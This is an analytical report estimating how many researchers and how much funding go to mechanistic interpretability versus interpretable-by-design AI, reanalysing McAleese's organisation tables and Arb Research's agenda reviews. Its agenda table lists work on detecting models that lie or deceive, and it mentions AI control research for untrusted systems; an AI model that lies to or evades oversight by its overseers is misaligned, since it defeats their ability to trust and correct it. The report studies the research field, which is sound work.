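# Estimates of researcher headcount and funding for mechanistic interpretability and for interpretable-by-design AI

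## What is being counted: two kinds of research and three ways to draw the boundary

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the workings of AI systems intelligible to people. This is difficult for neural networks, the systems behind language models and image classifiers, because engineers do not write the rules a network follows. They choose a structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. People cannot read the resulting weights the way they can read a program.

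Research on this problem takes two main forms. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers the internal computation of a trained neural network. Interpretable-by-design research builds models with an architecture or training method chosen so that people can follow how the model reaches its outputs. The effort behind the two can be compared by dividing the number of people or amount of money in mechanistic interpretability by the corresponding figure for interpretable-by-design AI. It is hard to decide who belongs on each side of this ratio because researchers draw the line in several places.

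### Tracing a circuit in a trained network

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a worked example of the first kind of research. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers Austin. It could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person would, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output alone doesn't show which happened.

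Single neurons are little help because most respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, a "replacement model", to reproduce the activity of Claude's neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name. For the Dallas phrase, the researchers computed which features raised which others, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The result was a small diagram called a circuit. In it, features for Dallas raise features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise features that make the word "Austin" more likely.

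The diagram describes the replacement model, so for Claude itself it is only a hypothesis. The researchers tested it on the original network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found with a matching phrase about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

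*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the general procedure to three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The Dallas study followed all three.

### Building a concept bottleneck

The standard example of the second kind is a model that grades knee x-rays for osteoarthritis, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The model works in two steps, whereas an ordinary network would go straight from pixels to a severity grade. The function g turns the x-ray x into scores for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the function f turns those scores into the grade. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the grade only through the ten scores. A radiologist who notices that the model has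 mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that score, and the grade changes to match.

The construction is simple. The researchers resized one layer of a standard network so that it had one unit per concept, and in the version that trains both parts together they minimised

error in the grade + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ close to zero the model becomes an ordinary network again.

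The bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than a standard network on the x-rays, with a typical error in the grade of 0.418 against 0.441. It was less accurate on a second task, which was to tell apart 200 species of birds using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The jointly trained model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs and the standard network on 17.5%, while versions that trained the two parts separately were wrong on about 24%. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the ten clinical concepts out of the standard x-ray network after training, but recovered them less accurately, with an error of 0.68 against about 0.53 for the bottleneck.

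The design has two limits. Somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, as radiologists had done for the knees. And g is itself an ordinary image network, so nobody can read how it arrives at "bone spur". The model can be read only from the concepts onward. Language models of this general kind now exist too. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents one whose makers can trace each piece of generated text to concepts that people understand.

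### Why researchers choose one or the other

The case for reverse engineering starts from the fact that developers design a network's training but not the capabilities it produces. Sharkey and colleagues argue that understanding a network's mechanisms would let people predict its behaviour on new inputs, monitor it and correct it. They add that networks often solve problems in ways nobody would have thought to specify. For example, one small network learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count restarts after the last hour, by using a Fourier transform, a method from the mathematics of waves. The researchers recognised the method only in retrospect, so a list of concepts drawn up beforehand would have missed it.

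Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the classic case for interpretable-by-design models. Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model is a second model, which must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes. Julius Adebayo, a co-founder of Guide Labs, extends the argument to language models in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). He writes that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer.

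Rudin's argument partly applies to mechanistic work. The replacement model in the Dallas study is an approximation, which is why the study's conclusions rest mostly on the experiments on Claude itself. Her evidence on accuracy is less applicable to language models because it comes from tables of meaningful facts. She points to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors, and to a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that does equally well. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of mechanistic methods, concludes that interpretable-by-design models typically fall short of opaque ones on large, complex tasks. The two camps mainly disagree about how far that gap can close. Guide Labs reports that its model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

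### The quarrel over the word "mechanistic"

Searching for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" is an unreliable way to count research because the phrase has several meanings. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses. The narrow technical use covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network. The paper's example is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed the earlier "A". The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals, causal or not. The narrow cultural use covers whatever a particular community produces, and the broad cultural use covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

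Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. Even the work on induction heads would not qualify, because it explains only one component of that path.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from other interpretability research, most of which concerned images and relied on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction. The approach was new in image research, but when it moved to language models in 2021, academics in natural language processing had been doing similar work since at least 2016 and had run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the discipline, worried about existential risk from AI, and published on forums and blogs. For a while, the label indicated who had written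 a paper more than what method it used. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic but left out the paper it credited with the technique.

The older community then began to use the label too. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe incentives for doing so, including students looking for advisers and millions in grants for mechanistic research from charities linked to effective altruism. This makes growth much harder to measure. A university group that trained probes (simple classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity) in 2019 might count as having no mechanistic researchers that year but a full group of them in 2024, even if the same people were doing much the same work. Some of the growth since 2020 must be relabelling of this kind, but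 Saphra and Wiegreffe don't estimate how much.

Later definitions of the term differ. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things, and excludes concept-based work, in which researchers start from a human idea such as "deception" and look for it inside the network. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also treat concept-based work as a separate paradigm, but Sharkey and colleagues include it as one of two routes within the field. A technical definition is safest for counting: research that reverse-engineers the internal computation of a trained network, whoever does it and whatever they call it. Concept-based work is a borderline case under that definition. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue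 of research agendas, lists it separately from reverse engineering, so readers can include it in a count or leave it out.

"Interpretable by design" also lacks a precise boundary. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible and describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can follow every variable to models with one light constraint, such as a risk score that can only rise with age. For language models, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a usable test, which requires that the parts people can interpret be used in the computation, so that changing them changes the output.

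### Four borderline cases

Post-hoc explanation counts as neither mechanistic interpretability nor interpretable-by-design AI. It accounts for a finished model's outputs but need not describe the model's internal computation. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP vary the input and use the changes in output to estimate which parts of the input mattered. Post-hoc explanations can contain little information. In Rudin's example, the saliency map for "Siberian husky" on a photograph of a dog looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also separates inherent, post-hoc and mechanistic work.

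Gao and colleagues use "post-hoc" more broadly, for anything researchers do to a finished model, from LIME to causal experiments on its components. An estimate for post-hoc research using their definition would therefore include most of mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic researchers have also returned to attribution methods, so studies need to be classified by their claims rather than their tools. A study that uses attribution is mechanistic if it identifies which components carried out a computation, but not if it only ranks pixels or words.

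Sparse training is harder to classify. Researchers push most of a network's weights or activations to zero during training, so that the network has fewer connections and is easier to break into parts. Sharkey and colleagues count building "more easily decomposable models" as part of the first step of reverse engineering. Bereska and Gavves also treat sparse training as an approach within the mechanistic field, though they judge that it has proven difficult so far. But Gao and colleagues make sparsity one of their five families of interpretable design, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* mentions weight-sparse transformers (language models trained with most of their connections removed) alongside concept bottlenecks.

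The definitions favour the second reading. Changing the training so that people can follow the result is by-design work, and analysing how the resulting sparse network works is mechanistic work, even if the same person does both. Where a source gives a single figure for a team that does both, outsiders can't split it, so it has to stay in the category the source chose. That choice can change the ratio between the two fields considerably. If 200 people worked on the mechanistic side and 20 on the by-design side, the ratio would be 10. Moving a team of ten from the first to the second would cut it to 190/30, or 6.3.

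Gao and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks, as a form of interpretable design. But developers commonly adopt that structure to save computation, so counting all of them would put a large part of the AI industry on the by-design side. The by-design count should include only developers who choose the structure to make their models easier to understand.

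Research on formal guarantees about outputs falls outside both kinds, although the terms are easy to confuse. Arb Research files an agenda named "Guaranteed-Safe AI" under "Safety by construction". The aim is to have an AI system produce something, such as software, with a quantitative guarantee that the product meets a formal specification. People could then rely on the software without knowing how the system arrived at it. One stated use is to get trustworthy outputs from systems that nobody fully trusts. If a project of this type also builds a model of the world that people can read, that part counts as interpretable-by-design research.

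The remaining case is a program built from calls to a language model, where one call might extract the facts of a case, a second apply a rule and a third write the answer. The intermediate results are plain text, and editing them changes the answer, so such a program arguably passes the test that Gao and colleagues propose. Most of these programs still count as neither mechanistic interpretability nor interpretable-by-design AI, because each call is itself opaque and the text it produces need not reflect the underlying computation. Arb Research draws a similar line when it separates monitoring a model's written reasoning from studying its internal states. The first half of a concept bottleneck is opaque too, but its designers define the intermediate values in advance and can measure how accurately the model predicts each one. A program of model calls counts as interpretable by design if it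 meets the same standard.

### Narrow, middle and wide counts

Even with these rules, an estimate depends on how much of the research world it includes. Most available estimates use one of three boundaries.

| Count | Mechanistic side | By-design side |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Organisations and agendas in lists of AI safety work | The few groups in those lists that build interpretable models |
| Middle: the narrow count plus | Company teams and startups missing from the lists; academics who reverse-engineer language models | Company teams and startups missing from the lists; academics who build interpretable language models |
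| Wide: the middle count plus | Researchers who reverse-engineer networks for images and other data | Researchers who build interpretable models for tables, images and other data |

The narrow count suits people who care about AI safety as a field, but its definition of safety favours mechanistic interpretability. Arb Research defines safety as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, and researchers with that motive have mostly chosen to study networks that have already been trained. Its interpretability section, which it describes as not "very conceptually clean", has no entry for building interpretable models. A paper on a training method meant to produce such models is listed under "Other interpretability".

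The middle boundary adds members of the BlackboxNLP community who study the internal computation of language models, whether or not they use the word "mechanistic". It also adds academics who develop designs such as the Backpack language model, which gives every word a fixed set of "sense vectors" and makes predictions from weighted sums of them. Of the three boundaries, this one makes the two kinds of research most comparable, because both work on the same kind of system.

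The wide count adds a much older literature, including generalized additive models, which statisticians proposed in 1986 and which predict an outcome as a sum of separate curves, one per variable. The by-design side also gains decision trees, short lists of rules and concept bottlenecks for medical images, while the mechanistic side gains a smaller and newer body of work on image networks. The ratio should therefore fall, possibly by a lot. The by-design figure is also most likely to be too low in this count. Rudin remarks that many papers on interpretable models have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title, so a keyword search would miss them.

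### People and money

Headcount is the number of people who do any of the work. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time. If a university group has a professor who spends a fifth of her week on the topic, four doctoral students who each spend half of theirs and one postdoctoral researcher who works on nothing else, its headcount is six and its FTE count is 3.2 (0.2 + 2 + 1). Converting headcount to FTEs requires knowing how each person divides the week, which public sources seldom show.

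Funding is also hard to count. Grant totals record money promised rather than money spent. If a foundation awards $1.5 million over three years, the whole sum appears in the year of the announcement, while the group spends perhaps $500,000 a year and its university may keep part of that for overheads. Spending also doesn't convert to headcount at a fixed rate, since a doctoral student costs far less than an engineer at an AI company. Many sources give no amounts. Arb Research mostly names funders, and its entry for one popular mechanistic agenda reads "everyone, roughly".

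The venture capital a company raises can overstate its research spending, because the company may hold the cash for years and spend much of it on sales staff, computing or products with little connection to research. Spending on interpretability teams inside large AI companies can be missed, because their employers pay them out of general funds and the money may not appear in records of grants or funding rounds.

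Even with perfect accounts, headcount and funding would give different ratios. A mechanistic team usually starts from a network that somebody else paid to train. Its own computing can be expensive, as the 30 million features of the Dallas study suggest, but the cost of training Claude 3.5 Haiku is not an interpretability expense. A team that builds an interpretable language model from scratch has to pay for the training, which in Guide Labs' case used 1.35 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. With equal numbers of researchers, by-design work could well cost more, and the ratio of mechanistic to by-design research would then be lower in dollars than in people. The difference shrinks where designers adapt an existing network, as Koh and colleagues did for the x-rays.

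## Counting people by organisation

One way to measure a research field is to list its organisations, estimate how many people work at each and add up the estimates. Stephen McAleese has done this twice for AI safety. He estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and about 600 technical full-time equivalents in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. For the 2025 estimate he also assigned each organisation a topic, which makes it possible to count the people working on interpretability. Both counts are narrow because they include only groups that McAleese recognised as doing AI safety work.

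### From a web search to a total

McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and compiles a report, to find organisations for the 2025 list. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, shared further data. McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and who had worked on them. He calls the final number "an intuitive guess". For large companies such as Google DeepMind, he based his estimates on research agendas and publications. He tried to count teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledges that this misses staff who do such work only some of the time.

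Each organisation then got one row in a spreadsheet, with its founding year, its closing year if it had shut, one category and one number of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

The first version of the list had 70 rows and a stated total of 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and McAleese replied that this was a mistake. The corrected table lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, and its rows add up to 629 FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations. The exponential curve he fitted to the yearly totals rises by 21% a year. The interpretability rows are the same in both versions.

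### Ten organisations, 118 to 4

Ten rows carry the label "Interpretability":

| Organisation | Type | Founding year in the table | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | Startup | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | Research organisation | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | University group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | Research organisation | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | University group | 2022 | 5 |
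| Tilde | Research lab | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | Startup | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | Research organisation | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | Research organisation | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **122** |

That is a fifth of all active FTEs on the list. Only a miscellaneous category, with 190, is larger.

Guide Labs, the maker of Steerling-8B, is the only one of the ten organisations in McAleese's table whose main business is building interpretable-by-design models. If the other nine all count as mechanistic, the 122 FTEs divide into 118 on mechanistic interpretability and 4 on interpretable-by-design AI, a ratio of 29.5 to 1. McAleese doesn't divide the 122 any further, so this rough split is a calculation from his table, not his finding.

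The ratio depends heavily on the guess that Guide Labs has 4 researchers. A guess of 3 would make the ratio 39, and a guess of 5 would make it 24. The company profile *Guide Labs*, from the startup investor Y Combinator, lists a team of nine, which would lower the ratio to 13. But that figure may include staff who do no research, and it is probably more recent than the table. Updating only one of the table's ten rows would bias the comparison.

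Two of the other nine organisations, Tegmark's group at MIT and Tilde Research, are also hard to place. Tegmark, a physicist, writes that the best chance of beneficial advanced AI involves replacing black-box neural networks with "intelligible intelligence". His group uses tools from physics and information theory to turn opaque networks into more understandable systems, for instance by discovering symbolic formulas automatically. This work can start with a trained network, as mechanistic research does, and end with a different model that people can read. Tilde has a similar overlap, as it says in the announcement of a talk at Stanford that its circuit-level analyses of large models have guided its decisions about architecture and training.

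Moving Tegmark's group to the by-design side changes the count to 113 against 9, a ratio of 12.6. Moving Tilde as well makes it 108 against 14, or 7.7, so reclassifying only ten of the 122 people cuts the ratio by almost three quarters. Neither group belongs wholly on the by-design side, so 7.7 is too low as an estimate.

### One label per organisation

Google DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team, and McAleese cited it in a reply to a reader as an example of the teams he meant to include. But the 122 excludes its members, because the table lists all 30 of DeepMind's FTEs under miscellaneous technical research. The table lists OpenAI's 15 FTEs under "LLM safety", so the 122 also excludes any interpretability researchers among them.

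Counting by organisation can leave a prominent researcher such as Neel Nanda out of the interpretability figures. In 2022, Nanda was working independently, and McAleese's list had no topics and put independent researchers in a row called "Other". By 2025 Nanda was at DeepMind and was therefore counted under the miscellaneous label.

The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives some idea of how many organisations this affects, since it includes people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, METR and MATS, which all have other labels in the table. Together they account for 120 FTEs, almost as many as the whole interpretability category. One co-author is little evidence of what the rest of an organisation does, and METR and Apollo are in the table for their work on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. But if a quarter of those 120 FTEs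 worked on mechanistic interpretability, the mechanistic total would rise from 118 to 148 and the ratio from 29.5 to 37.

For Anthropic, the error may be in the opposite direction. The company also does safety research unrelated to interpretability, but the table has only one technical row for it, with 40 FTEs. If the 40 covers all of its safety researchers, the mechanistic total is too high. If it covers only the interpretability team, the list omits Anthropic's other safety researchers. When a reader remarked that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind looked small, McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating them, since both companies had grown quickly. He didn't say whom the 40 covers. Anthropic makes up a third of the mechanistic total, so its row affects that total more than any other.

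### Guessed sizes and missing groups

Readers thought the table's figures for two organisations were too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, while the table listed 10. Another reader believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table listed 30. Neither organisation has the interpretability label, but McAleese used the same method to estimate the sizes of the ten that do.

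McAleese's earlier list, from 2022, made such errors more visible by giving a range for every organisation. It put the technical field as a whole at 277 researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. He got those limits by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which would be right only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. A reanalysis published in January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, made minor changes to his categories and found a similar spread, with a mean of 267 and a 90% interval of 110 to 552.

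The 2025 table has no ranges, but earlier ranges give an idea of how wide they might be. In 2022 McAleese put Anthropic at 15 researchers, with a range of 5 to 40 and low confidence. If the 2025 figure of 40 had the same proportional uncertainty, its range would be 13 to 107. The mechanistic total would then be between 91 and 185, and the ratio between 23 and 46, even if every other row were exact.

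An error that changed all ten organisations' headcounts by the same factor would not affect the ratio. If every team were twice as large, the totals would be 236 and 8, and the ratio would still be 29.5. Missing organisations are a more serious problem, because they are unlikely to be missing in equal proportion from the two fields.

The researcher from CHAI also argued that the list as a whole counted people at AI safety organisations and so left out many who do relevant work elsewhere, particularly in universities. He pointed out that many Chinese groups were absent too. The table includes one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. McAleese accepted the first point, describing the total as a proxy for the size of the field, and asked for the names of Chinese groups to add.

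For these reasons, some mechanistic researchers are missing from the table. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has co-authors at Leap Laboratories, Tel Aviv University and the University of Melbourne, none of which is in the table. Independent researchers are largely missing too. In 2022 they were in the "Other" row, along with students and people in training programmes. That row held 80 of the 277 researchers, and the 2025 table has no such row.

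The count probably misses a larger share of by-design researchers than of mechanistic ones. Academics who build concept bottlenecks or interpretable language models mostly don't describe themselves as AI safety researchers, so a search for AI safety organisations is unlikely to find them. The by-design count is also so small that each omission has a large effect on the ratio of mechanistic to by-design researchers. Adding one university group of six to the by-design side would lower the ratio from 29.5 to 11.8, while adding a group of the same size to the mechanistic side would raise it only to 31.

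### Growth that comes from founding dates

The table doesn't show how each organisation grew, because it gives a founding year but only one size for each. McAleese confirmed in the comments that his graphs use that size for every year since the organisation began, so DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. One reader, who remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, thought the graph's figure of about 50 was too high. McAleese agreed and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size.

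Both assumptions can be applied to the ten interpretability organisations:

| Year | Present size in every year | Straight-line growth from 1 FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

In the first series, each year's increase is the 2025 headcount of the organisations founded that year. The total almost doubles in 2024 because six organisations were founded that year, and it stays flat in 2025 because none was founded after 2024. Assuming straight-line growth instead makes the early increases smoother and moves the largest one to 2025. Nobody measured the pre-2025 numbers in either column.

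The ratio has the same problem. The table lists no by-design organisation before 2024, so the ratio is undefined for earlier years. If sizes are held constant, it is 29.5 in both 2024 and 2025. If sizes grow in a straight line, it falls from about 52 in 2024 to 29.5 in 2025, only because Guide Labs grows from one person to four. Y Combinator gives the company's founding year as 2023, one year earlier than the table does. Correcting only that date would give a ratio of 16 for 2023 under constant sizes.

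Using founding dates can also leave out earlier work, as the zero for 2020 does. Bau worked on his doctorate at MIT from 2015 to 2021, with a thesis called *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, but the table dates his group from 2022, when he became an assistant professor at Northeastern University.

The assumption of constant organisation sizes also distorts the estimated growth of the whole field. The corrected 2025 table implies 386 technical FTEs in 2022, but McAleese's estimate at the time was 277. Annual growth up to 2025 is about 16% if the starting figure is 386 and about 30% if it is 277. The 30% figure is probably too high, since McAleese says the newer list includes more organisations, and some of those already existed in 2022. Another reader observed that his figures for past years had risen with each revision and suggested that he might now be undercounting the field by 50–100%.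 McAleese replied that two possible reasons for the increases were the additional organisations and the switch to constant sizes.

### A check against 2022

The reconstruction can be tested against a 2022 survey by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They spent about 75 hours describing who was working on technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. For most groups, they give the problem being addressed, the approach and a rough size. They warn that they knew little about academic work and included only a few academics.

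Three of the organisations in the summary included interpretability in their approach. Anthropic had about 35 technical staff (a figure marked with a question mark), Conjecture had about 20 FTEs, and Redwood Research had 12 to 15 research staff. These add up to about 70, but the number working on interpretability must have been well below that because all three organisations also did other work. Anthropic was training language models to be helpful and harmless, Conjecture was trying to automate alignment research, and Redwood was training models on examples designed to make them fail.

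The constant-size series has 57 people in 2022, which is compatible with that ceiling only by accident. It includes 40 interpretability researchers at Anthropic in a year when Larsen and Lifland thought the company had about 35 technical staff in total. McAleese's figure for Anthropic that year was 15. Assuming straight-line growth instead gives 11, which is more plausible.

Conjecture and Redwood don't appear in the series because the 2025 table files Conjecture under miscellaneous research and Redwood under "AI control", which covers methods for using AI systems safely even when people can't trust them. Each organisation has one category for its entire history, so the series leaves out Redwood's interpretability work in 2022. The series therefore has too many people at Anthropic in 2022 and too few elsewhere, and the two errors happen to offset each other.

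The survey's summary includes no organisation dedicated mainly to building interpretable models, which fits the zero that McAleese's table implies for that year. Some by-design work was going on inside other groups, however. Larsen and Lifland mention that Anthropic had tried a "softmax linear unit", a change to a network's architecture that encourages each neuron to represent only one thing. Its designers were doing by-design research, but a count by organisation includes them under mechanistic interpretability, so the zero is accurate for dedicated organisations but too low as a count of people doing by-design work.

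No comparable list with a breakdown by topic seems to exist for 2026. The closest source is a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which gives a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. Olson writes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people across all safety roles.

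## Counting people by research agenda

An estimator can also count people by line of research, called an agenda, instead of by employer. This means listing the agendas and guessing how many FTEs work on each. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which McAleese's table lists under a miscellaneous label, can then count towards interpretability.

Gavin Leech of Arb Research and several co-authors have published three lists of this kind for AI safety, all of them narrow counts: *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and Arb Research's 2025 catalogue, which covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025.

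### How an agenda gets its number

Most entries give a short description of the agenda, some names, recent papers, funders and an estimated number of FTEs. The reviews are called "shallow" because the team members are not specialists in most of the topics and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. In both years they used only public information, which Arb Research says puts the results "off by some additional unknown factor". Leech also drew on private correspondence in 2023.

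The search for agendas became more systematic between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 an agenda qualified if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. For 2025 the team searched preprints for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and collected the papers of about 120 safety researchers. They used language models to pre-sort more than 3,000 links, then people went through them by hand. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

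The notes on method describe how the team found and sorted papers, but not how it estimated FTEs. Most of the figures are round ranges such as 1–10, 10–50 or 10–100, so they are closer to orders of magnitude than to counts. A few come from the researchers. For example, Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, commented under the 2024 review that his project had averaged two FTEs that year, and its entry now gives that number.

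The 2023 review describes its figures as "full time employee estimates", but it is unclear whether they count full-time equivalents (FTEs) or only people who work full time on an agenda. Two people who each spend half their time on an agenda would count as one FTE, but neither would count as a full-time employee.

### Three years of reverse engineering

The entry closest to mechanistic interpretability appears in all three reviews. The last two also include an entry for sparse coding, the technique that produced the features in the Dallas study.

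| Review | Reverse engineering (FTEs) | What that entry covers | Sparse coding (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80? | Complete reconstruction of a network's algorithms, circuit by circuit | No separate entry |
| 2024 | 100+ | Any principled attempt to break a network into parts and interpret them | 10–50 |
| 2025 | 100–200 | Breaking a network into circuits, describing what they compute and testing their causal effects | 50–100 |

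If the first column described a single category, that category would have grown from 80 people to between 100 and 200 in the two years to 2025, or by 12% to 58% a year. Arb Research estimates that the whole safety field is growing by about 20% a year, which would turn 80 people into 115 over two years. The figures are therefore consistent with growth at the field's rate or much faster.

But the reverse-engineering category changed each year. The 2023 entry was about complete reconstruction, although its list of papers included early work on sparse features. In 2024 sparse coding got its own entry, and the team called the reverse-engineering entry a "catch-all" that overlapped heavily with the others in its section. The team also noted that most of these agendas no longer aimed at complete reconstruction. The 2025 definition is narrower again, and a new entry called "Pragmatic interpretability"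 covers people who apply lightweight tools to specific safety problems.

Neel Nanda's listings show how this affects the counts. Leech listed him under reverse engineering in 2023. The 2024 review lists him under both reverse engineering and sparse coding, and the 2025 review lists him under five other interpretability agendas but neither of those two. His interests did shift, since he was the lead author of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in 2025. But he was an interpretability researcher throughout, and a reader who followed only the reverse-engineering entry would have thought he had left the field.

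The sparse coding figures are better evidence of growth, because the two reviews define the agenda in the same words and the 2025 range starts where the 2024 range ends. However, the team spent twice as long on each entry in 2025 and searched more widely. Arb Research gives two reasons why the latest review had so many more links than its predecessor: "We looked harder and the field has grown." Both could also explain a higher FTE estimate. Sparse coding also had a setback in 2025, when DeepMind's mechanistic team published negative results and gave the technique a lower priority. Other groups may have more than made up for that, but the ranges are too rough to show whether they did.

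Some estimates in the series fell even though the actual headcount probably did not. Leech estimated "60?" FTEs for Anthropic's safety work in 2023, and the 2024 review lists 10–50 under a nearly identical description. The estimate for improving models by training on their outputs, which most AI companies do, went from 1000+ in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025. The companies probably did not halve those teams in a year. A rise from 80 to 150 could likewise come from the estimation method rather than from real growth.

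### Fourteen agendas, 384 to 934

Arb Research's 2025 section on interpretability contains fourteen agendas, all with an FTE estimate:

| Agenda | What researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Find circuits and test what they compute | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's activity into features | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Look inside the network for human concepts such as deception | 50–100 |
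| Activation engineering | Change internal activity to steer outputs | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to specific safety problems | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | Anything that fits nowhere else | 30–60 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structures form during training | 10–50 |
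| Representation geometry | Study the shape of internal representations | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 |
| Model diffing | Compare a network before and after fine-tuning | 10–30 |
| Causal abstractions | Match a network to a simpler causal model | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | Compare learning in AI systems and people | 4 |
| **Sum** | | **384–934** |

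The sum is three to eight times the 118 FTEs on the mechanistic side of McAleese's table. Arb Research warns that people and work can appear under several agendas, so the sum is not a headcount. The names in the entries give some idea of how often people are repeated. Excluding organisations, the fourteen lists contain 125 names, which belong to 102 different people. Seventeen of them appear more than once, including Nanda, who appears five times, and Jack Lindsey, Sam Marks and Lee Sharkey, who appear three times each.

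Listing the same researcher under several agendas would not inflate a true FTE count. Someone who divided the week equally among five agendas would add 0.2 to each, for a total of one. The sum is too high if the team counted the same researcher as a whole person in every entry, and nothing in the review suggests that it divided anyone's time. If it counted everyone in full, and the unnamed researchers overlap as much as the named ones, the sum should fall by 18%, to about 313–762. This correction is a guess, because the lists favour well-known people, who may contribute to more agendas than their students do.

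"Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" have the same ten names in the same order, and both have an estimate of 30–60 FTEs. The list suits "Other interpretability" better because it includes the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose writings on interpretability appear under that entry and who are unlikely to be building lightweight safety tools. Somebody probably copied the names, and perhaps the estimate, from one entry to the other by mistake. Counting the pair once lowers the total to 354–874 FTEs.

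The range is also wider than it needs to be because, like McAleese's 2022 range, it sums the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of roughly 570–750. The narrower range would look more precise but would still include any double counting.

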